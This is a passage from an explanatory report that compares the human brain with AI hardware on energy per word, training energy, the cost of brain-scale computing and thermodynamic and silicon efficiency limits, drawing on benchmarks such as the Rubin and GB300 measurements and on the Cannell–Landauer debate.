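Five percent of 20 watts is 1 watt, or 0.3 joules per word at 200 words per minute. Qwen happens to use the same energy per word with 512 conversations. The brain figure is only a rough estimate of the extra energy needed for each word, because the review covered demanding tasks in general rather than conversation. The resting brain also processes memories and plans, some of which may end up in what the person says next.

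The full 6 joules, which includes the energy for running the body and the senses, is the fairer figure for a complete system. The 0.3 joules a brain uses for one more word should be compared with the GPU's m, which is 0.26 joules per word for Qwen. It would be inconsistent to count only the extra effort for the brain but all the energy for the GPU.

The figure of 6 joules per word also applies only to someone who talks all the time, much as the benchmark figure applies only to a full server. A brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, so someone who talks for two hours a day, saying 24,000 words, uses 72 joules per word. Counting the whole body's 100 watts would raise the figure for nonstop speech from 6 to 30 joules per word.

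A machine that watched its surroundings while it talked would also use more energy. In the three Qwen models that Chung and colleagues tested, adding images multiplied the energy per token by 1.1 to 5.2, and adding video multiplied it by 1.3 to 15. A 15-fold increase would raise 0.30 joules per word to 4.5. That is still below the brain's 6 joules per word, but the GPU would be doing far less than a brain, which also runs a body.

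The benchmark measures only the energy used by the GPUs, which Chung and colleagues say account for 50 to 70% of the data centre's power. Google measured total energy at 1.72 times accelerator energy, which puts the accelerators' share at 58%, within that range. Multiplying by 1.72 raises Qwen's figure to 0.52 joules per word, and the brain still uses more than 11 times as much.

### Better answers and silent reasoning

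Comparing energy per word is fair only if the words are equally useful, and a model with 3 billion weights may not produce what an expert would. Larger models use more energy per token, but the increase is smaller than the increase in size. In *TokenPowerBench* (2025), going from 1 billion to 70 billion weights within the Llama 3 family multiplied the energy per token by 7.3. Mixture-of-experts models use even less energy for their size. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 32B needed 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, which uses 3 billion of them at a time.

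Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that machines have not caught up with brains, which they call by far the most energy-efficient computers known. They point out that the largest supercomputer draws over a million times as much power as a brain, and that language models do not attempt the kind of dynamic thinking people need for tasks such as driving. They also cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year.

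The first comparison leaves out how much work the supercomputer does, and a machine that uses a million times the power may serve many people. The calculation about mimicking a brain starts from the Blue Brain Project's biologically detailed simulations, so it estimates the energy needed to copy the brain's biology rather than to match its output. The point about driving is stronger, because energy per word is a measure for language and does not carry over to controlling a body.

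Reasoning models use more energy per response because they generate thousands of tokens before they answer. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with problem-solving, with the models' reasoning switched on. Responses averaged 717 tokens in conversation and 6,988 in problem-solving. Each problem-solving response used 25 times as much energy, because the outputs were longer and took up more memory, which left room for fewer users per batch.

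For Qwen 3 32B, a response took 2,192 joules with reasoning and 95 without. If the visible part of the reasoning model's response were as long as an ordinary reply, about 310 words, the model would use 7 joules per visible word, slightly more than the 6 joules a speaking brain uses. But the brain figure excludes the thinking people do before they speak or write. Someone who spends an eight-hour day writing a 1,000-word report uses 576 joules of brain energy per word.

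Comparing whole tasks avoids deciding which words to count. Chung and colleagues themselves prefer energy per response, partly because some models give longer answers than others to the same prompt. Dividing that energy by 20 watts gives the time for which it could power a brain:

| Task | Energy | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, ordinary reply | 95 J | 5 seconds |
| Average of all models, ordinary reply | 184 J | 9 seconds |
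| Google's Gemini, median text prompt | 864 J | 43 seconds |
| Qwen 3 32B, problem with reasoning | 2,192 J | 1.8 minutes |
| Average of all models, problem with reasoning | 4,625 J | 3.9 minutes |

Google measured the Gemini figure of 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, including cooling and other overhead. The other figures cover only GPUs, and including the rest of the data centre would raise the last row to about 6.6 minutes. The average model therefore uses less energy than a brain on any problem it can solve that takes a person more than seven minutes. The margin will be smaller for AI agents, which work through many steps on their own. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites usage data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request.

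### Tokens per megawatt

Data-centre operators usually use the inverse measure, tokens per second per megawatt. A megawatt could power 50,000 brains, which together could produce about 333,000 tokens of speech per second. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) warns that the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. One of the main reasons is the speed at which each user receives tokens.

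Generating tokens faster for each user requires smaller batches, which reduces a GPU's total output. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Speech needs only 6.7 tokens per second, so a GPU serving each user at that speed could use very large batches.

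The first measurements of NVIDIA's Rubin were taken at the fast end of the range. CoreWeave, a cloud company, tested a pre-production rack of 72 Rubin GPUs with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports an output of 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt of total facility power when each user receives 300 tokens per second. Each token therefore takes 10.4 joules and each word 21, more than three times the brain's figure.

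Each user receives those words 45 times faster than a person could speak them. The 21 joules per word of the answer includes the energy for reading a prompt eight times as long as the answer. The figure is 2.3 joules per word when the energy is divided among all the words the machine reads or writes.

The table adds other systems that give each user very fast answers. Where no facility figure exists, it uses rated or estimated power.

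| System and model | Who measured the speed | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per megawatt | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin rack, DeepSeek R1 | CoreWeave | 300 | 96,446 | 21 |
| Rubin rack, DeepSeek R1 | CoreWeave | 350 | 70,703 | 28 |
| GB300 rack, DeepSeek R1 | SemiAnalysis | 300 | about 18,000 | 112 |
| Eight B200s, GLM-5, one user | SemiAnalysis | 340 | 42,500 | 47 |
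| 256 Groq 3 LPUs, 31-billion-weight model, one user | Reported by ServeTheHome | 11,000 | 72,000 | 28 |
| Cerebras CS-4, GPT-OSS-120B, if it served one user | Cerebras | 4,400 | 31,000–37,000 | 55–64 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models differ in size and the power figures cover different equipment. The B200 and LPU figures cover only the chips, and the LPUs' wattage is unconfirmed. Still, every system that serves one user at high speed uses several times the brain's energy per word. Benchmarks of this kind do not yet cover neuromorphic chips.

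Cerebras reports the CS-4's speed per user but gives its energy efficiency only relative to the CS-3, claiming up to ten times the throughput per watt. If one rack can hold GPT-OSS-120B, it would have to serve about ten users at 4,400 tokens per second each to match the brain's energy per word. This may be possible, because a chain of wafers can process several users' tokens at once. More efficient arithmetic can't explain the claimed tenfold gain, because the two systems perform almost the same number of operations per watt. The gain may come from faster links between wafers, or from comparing the systems at a speed that the CS-3 could barely reach.

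NVIDIA's comparisons depend on how fast each user receives tokens. CoreWeave announced that Rubin delivers ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues show that this figure applies at about 150 tokens per second per user and uses GB200 results from 2025, with year-old software. Compared with the newer GB300 running software from July 2026, Rubin delivers about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user and four times as many around 200. The ratio reaches 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, because the GB300 can barely run that fast.

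In August, NVIDIA claimed a larger gain for Rubin, measuring up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when running the 1.6-trillion-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. The test, SemiAnalysis's AgentX, replays recorded sessions of an AI coding agent, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. Rubin's faster memory helps more with such long inputs, so the result could overstate the gain for ordinary chat even if it is correct for coding agents.

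Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), an independent benchmark, measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests ran at 20 tokens per second per agent, which is three times the speed of speech, and at 60.

### Training a model and raising a person

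So far the comparison has left out the energy for learning. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of human life use as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights. The human figure is based on the whole body's 100 watts, since people gather what they learn by moving, looking and listening:

100 W × 25 years ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

Over a person's first 25 years, the brain alone would use 4.4 megawatt-hours. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours, and 1,000 megawatt-hours would cover the whole-body energy use of 46 people over their first 25 years.

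Whether training a 10-billion-weight model takes as much energy as one person uses in 25 years depends on how much text the developer uses. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. On H100s running at 40% of their dense 16-bit rating, with Google's overhead ratio, the person's 22 megawatt-hours would train the model on about 430 billion tokens. Developers now often train small models on trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion, the same model would use as much energy as 23 people do in 25 years.

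People learn from much less language. Someone who listened to speech for 16 hours a day would hear at most 1.8 billion words (3.5 billion tokens) in 25 years, less than a hundredth of the model's 430 billion tokens. A brain also has at least 10,000 times as many synapses as the model has weights. Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the difference to selective learning. The brain changes mainly the regions involved in an experience, while standard training computes a correction for every weight.

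One objection is that evolution shaped the brain's wiring and its rules for learning over hundreds of millions of years, using an enormous amount of energy, whereas a model starts from random weights. On this view, training corresponds to both evolution and childhood, so 25 years is too short a period to compare it with. Olin-Ammentorp's own list of human learning processes ranges from memories formed in seconds to evolution.

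One argument against counting the energy of evolution is that the genome is too small to specify most of the brain's detail. Its 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, roughly 0.001% of the 59 terabytes in the low estimate for synapses, so a person must learn or grow nearly all the detail. The genome's size alone doesn't rule out counting evolution, because a short set of instructions can still take a long search to find. But people also designed the models' architecture and wrote most of the text they learn from, and nobody adds the energy of those people's lives to a training run, so it is more consistent to leave out both histories than to count only one.

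The comparison favours the machine far more when its training energy is divided among all its users. A developer can train a model once and copy it to any number of computers, while every person has to grow up separately. If training takes 1 gigawatt-hour and 100 million people each receive 6,000 words from the model, training adds 6 joules per word, and more use would reduce this further. If a person says 20,000 words a day for 40 years, the 22 megawatt-hours used while growing up are spread over 292 million words, adding 270 joules per word.

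That calculation counts the energy used in childhood as energy spent on producing words, even though parents do not raise children to obtain words and a child would need food anyway. It also makes models that developers soon replace look more efficient than they are. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis already described GLM-5.1 as a generation behind, and a model that is out of date within months has less time to generate the tokens over which its training energy is spread. Failed runs and experiments also use energy beyond that of the final run.

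Later learning also takes a person very little energy. At 100 watts, the body uses 6,000 joules during a minute spent learning a new fact, and it would have used that energy anyway. Olin-Ammentorp finds no method yet that lets a large language model update only the relevant weights as efficiently as a brain does.

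## What brain-scale hardware costs to buy and to run

Over four years, hardware accounts for most of the cost of brain-scale computing, and electricity for only about 6%. Enough chips to reach the central rate in 16-bit arithmetic cost roughly $11,000, while an equally fast share of a complete machine costs about $27,000. A machine that holds 100 trillion weights costs about $39 million, because the buyer needs hundreds of GPUs just for their memory.

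### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI measures how much computing power buyers get per dollar by adding up the peak speed of all AI chips sold each quarter and dividing by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars. To make different number formats comparable, it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100's 989 teraflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic count as 1.6×10^16 bit-operations per second.

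The average dollar bought 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4×10^12 by the end of 2025. For the central rate in 16-bit arithmetic, the calculation is:

10^15 × 16 ÷ 1.4×10^12 = $11,400

The other rates scale in proportion:

| Chips bought | Low rate (10^14) | Central rate (10^15) | High rate (10^17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023, 16-bit | $2,900 | $29,000 | $2.9 million |
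| End of 2025, 16-bit | $1,100 | $11,000 | $1.1 million |
| End of 2025, 8-bit | $570 | $5,700 | $570,000 |

The 16-bit prices for 2025 are probably a little too low. NVIDIA's GB300 accounted for more than half of that quarter's spending, and Epoch AI gives it 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. At $40,000 to $50,000 per GPU, that implies about 6 to 7×10^16 bit-operations per second. The GB300's 2.5 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic come to only 4×10^16, so Epoch AI apparently used the chip's faster 4-bit speed. With the 16-bit speed, the central rate costs about $14,000.

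Some chips look much cheaper. Google's TPU v6e would reach the central rate for about $4,400, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the prices for NVIDIA's chips include the company's large profit margin.

Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with most of the gain coming after mid-2024, when Blackwell chips began to replace the H100. That is faster than the trend Epoch AI found in an earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, when performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years.

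### From chips to a complete machine

A complete GPU system costs much more than its chips. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) estimates from recent purchase orders that a rack of 72 GB300s costs just under $5 million, including about $3.4 million for the GPUs. Delivery, installation and network connection bring the total to $5.7 million, excluding the building.

The newer Rubin racks cost more. Morgan Stanley estimates $55,000 per Rubin GPU and $7.8 million per rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Another bank, Bernstein, expects a rack to cost $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

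The largest machine with a published price estimate is Colossus, a supercomputer built by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it had $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. It contained 200,000 H100 and H200 GPUs and had a dense 16-bit peak of 2×10^20 FLOP/s.

| Hardware | Price | Central rate, 16-bit | Central rate, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
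| H100, GPU only | $26,000 | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| Rubin, GPU only | $55,000 | $14,000 | $3,100 |
| Colossus | $7 billion | $35,000 | $17,500 |
| GB300 rack | $5.0 million | $28,000 | about $14,000 |
| Rubin rack | $7.8 million | $27,000 | $6,200 |

A Rubin rack is hardly cheaper per 16-bit operation than the GB300 rack it replaces. Its price advantage, like its power advantage, is in shorter number formats. These prices are also shares of the price of a whole machine, and hyperscale companies buy Rubin GPUs by the rack. One H100 has almost exactly the computing speed needed for a single brain at the central rate.

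### Paying for memory

The 348 Rubin GPUs that hold 100 trillion one-byte weights would cost $19 million alone. They fill five racks, which cost $39 million at Morgan Stanley's price or $46 million at Bernstein's. The lower price is about 6,300 times the $6,200 that 8-bit arithmetic at the central rate costs on a Rubin rack. Both are far below the $500 million that Hotz estimated for his machine in 2020.

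Buyers who need memory more than speed could save money with the older GB300. It also has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five racks could hold the same network for $25 million. They would draw less power, at 132 to 140 kilowatts per rack.

Most of the money goes on processors that simulating a single brain would barely use. Bernstein expects the newest high-bandwidth memory to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027, so 100 terabytes would cost $5.3 million, about a seventh of the price of the Rubin racks. A manufacturer that saw a market could therefore build a much cheaper machine with the same amount of memory and far fewer arithmetic circuits.

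### Hardware and electricity over four years

US industrial customers paid an average of 9.17 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2026, according to government figures cited by Data Gravity. At that price, a brain's 20 watts would cost less than a fifth of a cent per hour. Running the central rate in 8-bit arithmetic takes 143 watts at the Rubin facility, which would cost 1.3 cents per hour. The 100-terabyte machine's 0.87 megawatts would cost $80 per hour.

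Data-centre space costs more than the electricity. Data Gravity cites an average wholesale rate of $196 per kilowatt per month in North America. Such rates usually cover the building, power supply and cooling equipment, but not the electricity. The table spreads the price of the hardware over four years of continuous use, about 35,000 hours.

| Cost per hour on Rubin | Central rate, 16-bit | Central rate, 8-bit | 100 trillion weights |
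|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $0.77 | $0.18 | $1,113 |
| Data-centre space | $0.17 | $0.04 | $234 |
| Electricity | $0.06 | $0.01 | $80 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.23 | $1,427 |

The low rate would cost a tenth as much as the central rate, and the high rate a hundred times as much. In all three columns, hardware makes up 78% of the total and electricity 6%. Even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would stay below 9% of the total. Electricity's share was larger on older GPUs. At Colossus's power draw of 300 megawatts, four years of electricity for the central rate would cost about $4,800, on top of $35,000 of hardware.

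These totals are fairly close to a more detailed estimate by Ibarra and colleagues, who put an owner's full cost, including hardware, electricity and the data centre, at $3.57 per hour for each Rubin GPU, or $1,240 for 348. Their figure may assume a longer hardware life than these totals do, since many cloud companies write off AI servers over five or six years. They put the GB300 at $2.36 per hour, which would lower the cost of the 100-terabyte machine to about $820 per hour.

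Idle time affects cost more than the price of electricity does, because the owner pays for the hardware whether or not anyone uses it. Data Gravity calculates that each useful hour on a GB300 costs $2.56 if the rack is busy 90% of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60% of the time. Idle time also makes a single brain expensive to run on hundreds of GPUs.

### Rental prices

An hourly rental price covers all these costs plus the owner's profit. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 per hour in mid-October and the median of 36 advertised prices at $3.53. One H100 roughly matches the central rate in 16-bit arithmetic, so renting that rate costs about the same. Holding 100 trillion weights would take 1,250 H100s, which would cost about $3,400 per hour at the lower price.

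Newer GPUs rent for much more than they cost to own. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. The lower price is still four to five times what Ibarra and colleagues estimate a GB300 costs its owner per hour. At that price, the central rate in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $4 to $5.50 per hour, more than on the older H100.

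Part of the difference comes from the terms of each deal. S&P Global Energy, which introduced daily rental prices for four NVIDIA GPUs in December 2026, says that prices vary with the chip, the provider, the type of service and the contract. Renting a GPU that can be interrupted, for example, is a different service from renting one on demand. Prices also depend on the size of the order. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Musk as saying that they are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and rising for large blocks with fast networks. A machine for one brain-sized network would be a small block, but it would need a fast network.

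Rental prices are a poor guide to what computing costs to provide, and they can move in the opposite direction from the price of its output. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while token prices plunged. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Compared with a wage

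A brain-scale machine could cost more or less per hour than a worker who earns $30 an hour, depending on the assumed speed of the brain and, even more, on whether the machine has to store separate weights for each brain.

| Machine, at the owner's cost | Cost per hour | Multiple of a $30 wage |
|---|---|---|
| Central rate, 8-bit | $0.23 | 0.008 |
| Central rate, 16-bit | $1.00 | 0.03 |
| High rate, 8-bit | $23 | 0.8 |
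| High rate, 16-bit | $100 | 3.3 |
| One network of 100 trillion weights | $1,427 | 48 |

A single network of 100 trillion weights would cost as much as 48 workers. If 48 copies shared the weights, each would cost as much as one worker, and with 6,000 copies, the cost would fall to about 24 cents each, not counting the memory each copy needs for its own activity.

The low figures are weak evidence that a machine could replace the worker. They hold only if the chips run at their full rated speed and someone has software that makes 10^15 FLOP/s as useful as a person. They also leave out the cost of developing and training that software, and of a body for any job that needs one. An employer also pays for taxes, benefits and a place to work on top of the wage. The machine's hourly cost assumes that it works day and night. If it worked only 40 hours a week, each working hour would cost about four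 times as much. If machines could do the same work for a few cents, the wage would probably change too.

Hardware and people can also be compared by the price of the language they produce. A person talking for an hour at 200 words per minute says 12,000 words, or about 16,000 tokens at the 1.3 tokens per word typical of English text. Olin-Ammentorp's energy comparison uses a higher ratio of two tokens per word. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that generating a million tokens with DeepSeek R1 on Rubin costs $4.18, even at a very fast 350 tokens per second for each user. An hour of speech would therefore cost about 7 cents. This compares only the volume of language, and most people are paid for work other than talking.

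### Wafer-scale and neuromorphic prices

Prices for other kinds of hardware are much harder to find. Epoch AI's price series leaves out Cerebras and Groq and includes no neuromorphic chips.

In 2020, VentureBeat reported that a CS-1 cost several million dollars. Even at $2 million each, the share of one machine needed to reach the central rate at peak speed would have cost about $770,000, and the 5,556 machines needed to hold 100 trillion weights would have cost $11 billion.

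Newer wafers appear to be cheaper. Xie and colleagues put the price of the 20 to 40 systems needed to run DeepSeek V4 Pro at more than $20 million, so each wafer costs roughly $0.5 million or $1 million, depending on whether that price covers 40 systems or 20. They also expect a CS-4 wafer to cost about as much to build as a CS-3 wafer, despite being twice as fast.

At those prices, the CS-4 would reach the central rate in 16-bit arithmetic for $16,000 to $40,000, a range that includes the Rubin rack's $27,000. In 8-bit arithmetic it would cost about three to six times as much as Rubin. The difference is far larger for memory, since the 2,273 wafers that could hold 100 trillion weights would cost $1.1 to $2.3 billion, against $39 million for Rubin. Electricity also makes up a larger share of a wafer's cost. Running all those wafers at a combined 100 megawatts for four years would add about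 $320 million.

Neuromorphic machines have no market price comparable to a GPU's, and Intel's Hala Point is a research prototype. Storing 10^14 synapses would take 781 Hala Points, so each could cost no more than $50,000 to match the five Rubin racks on price. With 1,152 chips in each machine, that is $43 per chip, including its share of the processors, wiring and case.

Lower power use could not make up for a much higher price. At 1 watt per chip, the 781 machines would draw about 0.9 megawatts, slightly more than the Rubin GPUs. Even a neuromorphic machine that used no power would save only the $80 of electricity and $234 of data-centre space in the Rubin machine's hourly cost of $1,427. Its hardware could therefore cost at most 28% more before its total cost exceeded the Rubin machine's.

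## Physical limits and the rate of improvement

NVIDIA's Rubin facility needs 625 watts to match the central rate using 16-bit numbers, so a machine would have to be 31 times as efficient to do so on 20 watts. At the measured rates of improvement in AI hardware, this would take 10 to 12 years. Thermodynamics would allow efficiency to improve by a factor of millions, and conventional silicon could probably improve by a factor of nearly 200, but NVIDIA's newest chips have hardly improved in 16-bit arithmetic.

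### The energy of erasing a bit

A computer has to release heat whenever it erases information. Suppose that a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states before the reset and has one afterwards, so its entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell loses. Heat raises their entropy by its energy divided by their absolute temperature T, which gives a minimum:

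heat per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvins (37°C), the numbers are:

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3×10^-21 J per bit

20 W ÷ 3×10^-21 J ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

Carlsmith uses this result to look for an upper bound on the computing needed to match the brain. An ordinary arithmetic operation takes two numbers and returns one of the same length, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least eight bits. A computer running on 20 watts could then perform at most 9×10^20 such operations per second. Real multiplier circuits also discard intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient digital design erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 per second.

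### Why the bound is loose

These limits apply to digital computers, and the brain may not work like one. Carlsmith compares this to working out the maximum number of bricks in an old bridge from the amount of mortar, which is possible only if the bridge is made of brick. Some computations also take many operations without having to erase anything. Factoring the product of two primes, for example, loses no information, because each product has only one pair of prime factors.

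To get a bound on FLOP/s, Carlsmith must therefore also assume that each useful step in the brain uses at least the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, and that one floating-point operation is enough to reproduce that step. He finds both assumptions plausible, mainly because neurons are so wasteful by this standard. A single spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT, and even one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, releases about 25 kT. Paul Christiano, one of his advisers, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation, which would put the maximum below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that such arguments depend more on what neurons are like than on Landauer's limit.

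David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies the physics of computation, also expects the limit to give a substantial overestimate. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he explains that a neuron needs very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon and probably uses far more than the minimum energy to do it. He accepts Carlsmith's calculation as a rough first pass, though not one that a physics journal would publish. Landauer's formula applies to a cell with two equally likely states in surroundings at one temperature, but the brain constantly takes in new information, its bits are correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with several surroundings at once.

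Some biological processes get much closer to the minimum energy for computation than neurons appear to. Wolpert and his colleagues calculated that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, use only about 100 times that minimum. It is therefore hard to rule out some very efficient process in the brain, but nobody has found one that does much of the brain's computing.

### Cannell's practical minimum

Jacob Cannell, who estimated 1 kilowatt per brain-sized network assuming shared weights, argues that the brain is already close to the energy-efficiency limit for any practical machine. He was disputing AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamic limits allow. Cannell's minimum is much higher than Landauer's because it includes the energy for reliable switching, multiplication and wiring.

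His figure for switching comes from a formula for how often heat flips a switch by accident:

error rate = e^(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy that holds the switch in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the error rate is 50%, no better than chance. At 0.1 electronvolts (1 electronvolt is 1.6×10^-19 joules), it is still about 2%. At 1 electronvolt it drops below one in 10^16, which is low enough for a computer with billions of switches but takes more than 50 times Landauer's minimum energy.

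Multiplication takes far more energy. Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, in which the number of charged particles that cross represents the result. Random variation in a count of N particles is about √N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses about 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second take 0.1 to 1 watt.

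For wiring, Cannell assumes that a signal uses 1 electronvolt for every nanometre it travels. He estimates that the brain's axons and dendrites total 10^9 metres, or 10^18 nanometres, and each carry about 10 bits per second. The wiring then needs at least 1 to 2 watts. Since he puts the brain's total power at 10 watts, he concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of what is achievable at its size.

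### The dispute over wires

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online reply to Cannell, argues that none of these energy requirements is a law of physics. A switch needs a high energy barrier to be reliable, but a suitable machine can recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit, and has to release only kT ln 2. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue either. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital machine could multiply them using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about one twenty-thousandth of Cannell's figure. If the brain benefits from random noise, a machine can absorb noise from its surroundings and even gain a little energy from it.

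The disagreement is sharpest over wires, because moving a bit does not erase it. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. On Earth, light and superconducting wires can carry signals with very little loss. Whether engineers can fit them into a processor is a practical question that thermodynamics cannot settle.

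Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which, like brains, turn the energy of every bit into heat. He considered optical parts too large to replace the short wires on a chip, and superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. He also rejected the figure of 0.32 electronvolts because a real multiplier contains many switches and wires. But he agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation", and that reversible computers, which recover the energy of their bits, might eventually do better.

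Most of the dispute is therefore about which machines to consider. The reply is right about the thermodynamics, but reversible computers are a distant prospect. Michael Frank, one of the few researchers working on them, has said they would need engineering so precise that today's best devices would look as crude as stone tablets. Wolpert doubts that they would save energy at all, because reusing one means first erasing everything it has stored.

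Cannell's figure for wires describes today's chips well, but it is not a minimum even for conventional electronics. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the capacitance of on-chip wires, the charge they hold per volt, at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. The energy stored in a charged wire is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage. At 1 volt, this comes to 10^-19 joules per nanometre, close to Cannell's 1 electronvolt. At 0.1 volts, it falls to a hundredth of that, while in Cannell's model it could fall only tenfold. A wire 1 millimetre long would still store about 6,000 electronvolts at the lower voltage, enough to carry a signal reliably. The obstacle is that the transistors at each end are hard to run at such a low voltage.

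### Where the cortex spends its energy

Levy and Calvert found that the cortex uses 35 times as much energy for long-distance communication (3.5 watts) as for computation (0.1 watts), which is why wiring matters so much to this argument. Katti and colleagues quote lower figures from the same research, 1.67 and 0.05 watts, but the ratio is about the same.

Most of this energy therefore goes to sending signals, for which thermodynamics sets no minimum. Carrying the same signals through better wires might save most of it without changing how neurons compute. The 3.5 watts are only two to three times Cannell's minimum for wiring, which supports his view that the brain is efficient given the kind of wires it has.

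Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computation uses about 10^8 times the energy of an ideal device for each bit it produces. This is hard to compare with Cannell's factor of ten because a neuron combines thousands of inputs into a single output. Counting output bits therefore measures much less computation than counting a multiplication at every synapse.

### How far conventional silicon can go

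Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips by adding the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, partly because the shortest numbers give the highest efficiency and partly because published estimates of the brain's precision are similar. For each input, they chose a range that an ideal chip might achieve:

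| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 J |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Capacitance of the wires | 0.2 to 2 pF per cm |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

They then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7×10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. They assume the energy of a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits, so the limit is a quarter as high for 8-bit numbers and a sixteenth as high for 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The last column below gives the same comparison for the Rubin facility.

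| Format | Limit, teraflops per watt | Central rate | High rate | Limit compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 0.2 W | 21 W | 340 times |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 0.9 W | 85 W | 170 times |
| 16-bit | 290 | 3.4 W | 340 W | 180 times |

Whether the brain is near the limit of conventional technology depends on how fast it computes. If it works at the central rate, silicon could eventually do the same arithmetic on much less than 20 watts. If it works at the high rate, it is already about as efficient as the best 4-bit chip that Ho and colleagues think likely, and more efficient than the best chips for longer numbers. Their figure for an 8-bit operation, 0.9 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), almost equals Cannell's for an analogue synapse. On conventional hardware, switching from analogue to digital would therefore save much less energy than the reply's figure of 0.32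 electronvolts suggests.

The limit does not cover analogue, optical or reversible computers, or chips that compute inside their memory cells. It also leaves out most of the energy used to read external memory, because Ho and colleagues based the wire lengths on the arithmetic circuits.

Katti and colleagues give a far stricter limit, saying that conventional chips are approaching a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. At that energy, the central rate would always need at least 100 watts. But the Rubin facility's 4-bit rating already works out to 71 femtojoules per operation, or 91 if every rack draws full power. One of the two sources that Katti and colleagues cite, a paper by Ho and colleagues, puts the limit at 0.2 femtojoules for 4-bit numbers and 3.4 for 16-bit numbers. It also lists about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, but as the energy that present-day circuits use.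 The 100-femtojoule figure may therefore describe current technology rather than a limit, and any such figure is hard to interpret without a number format.

### From 625 watts to 20

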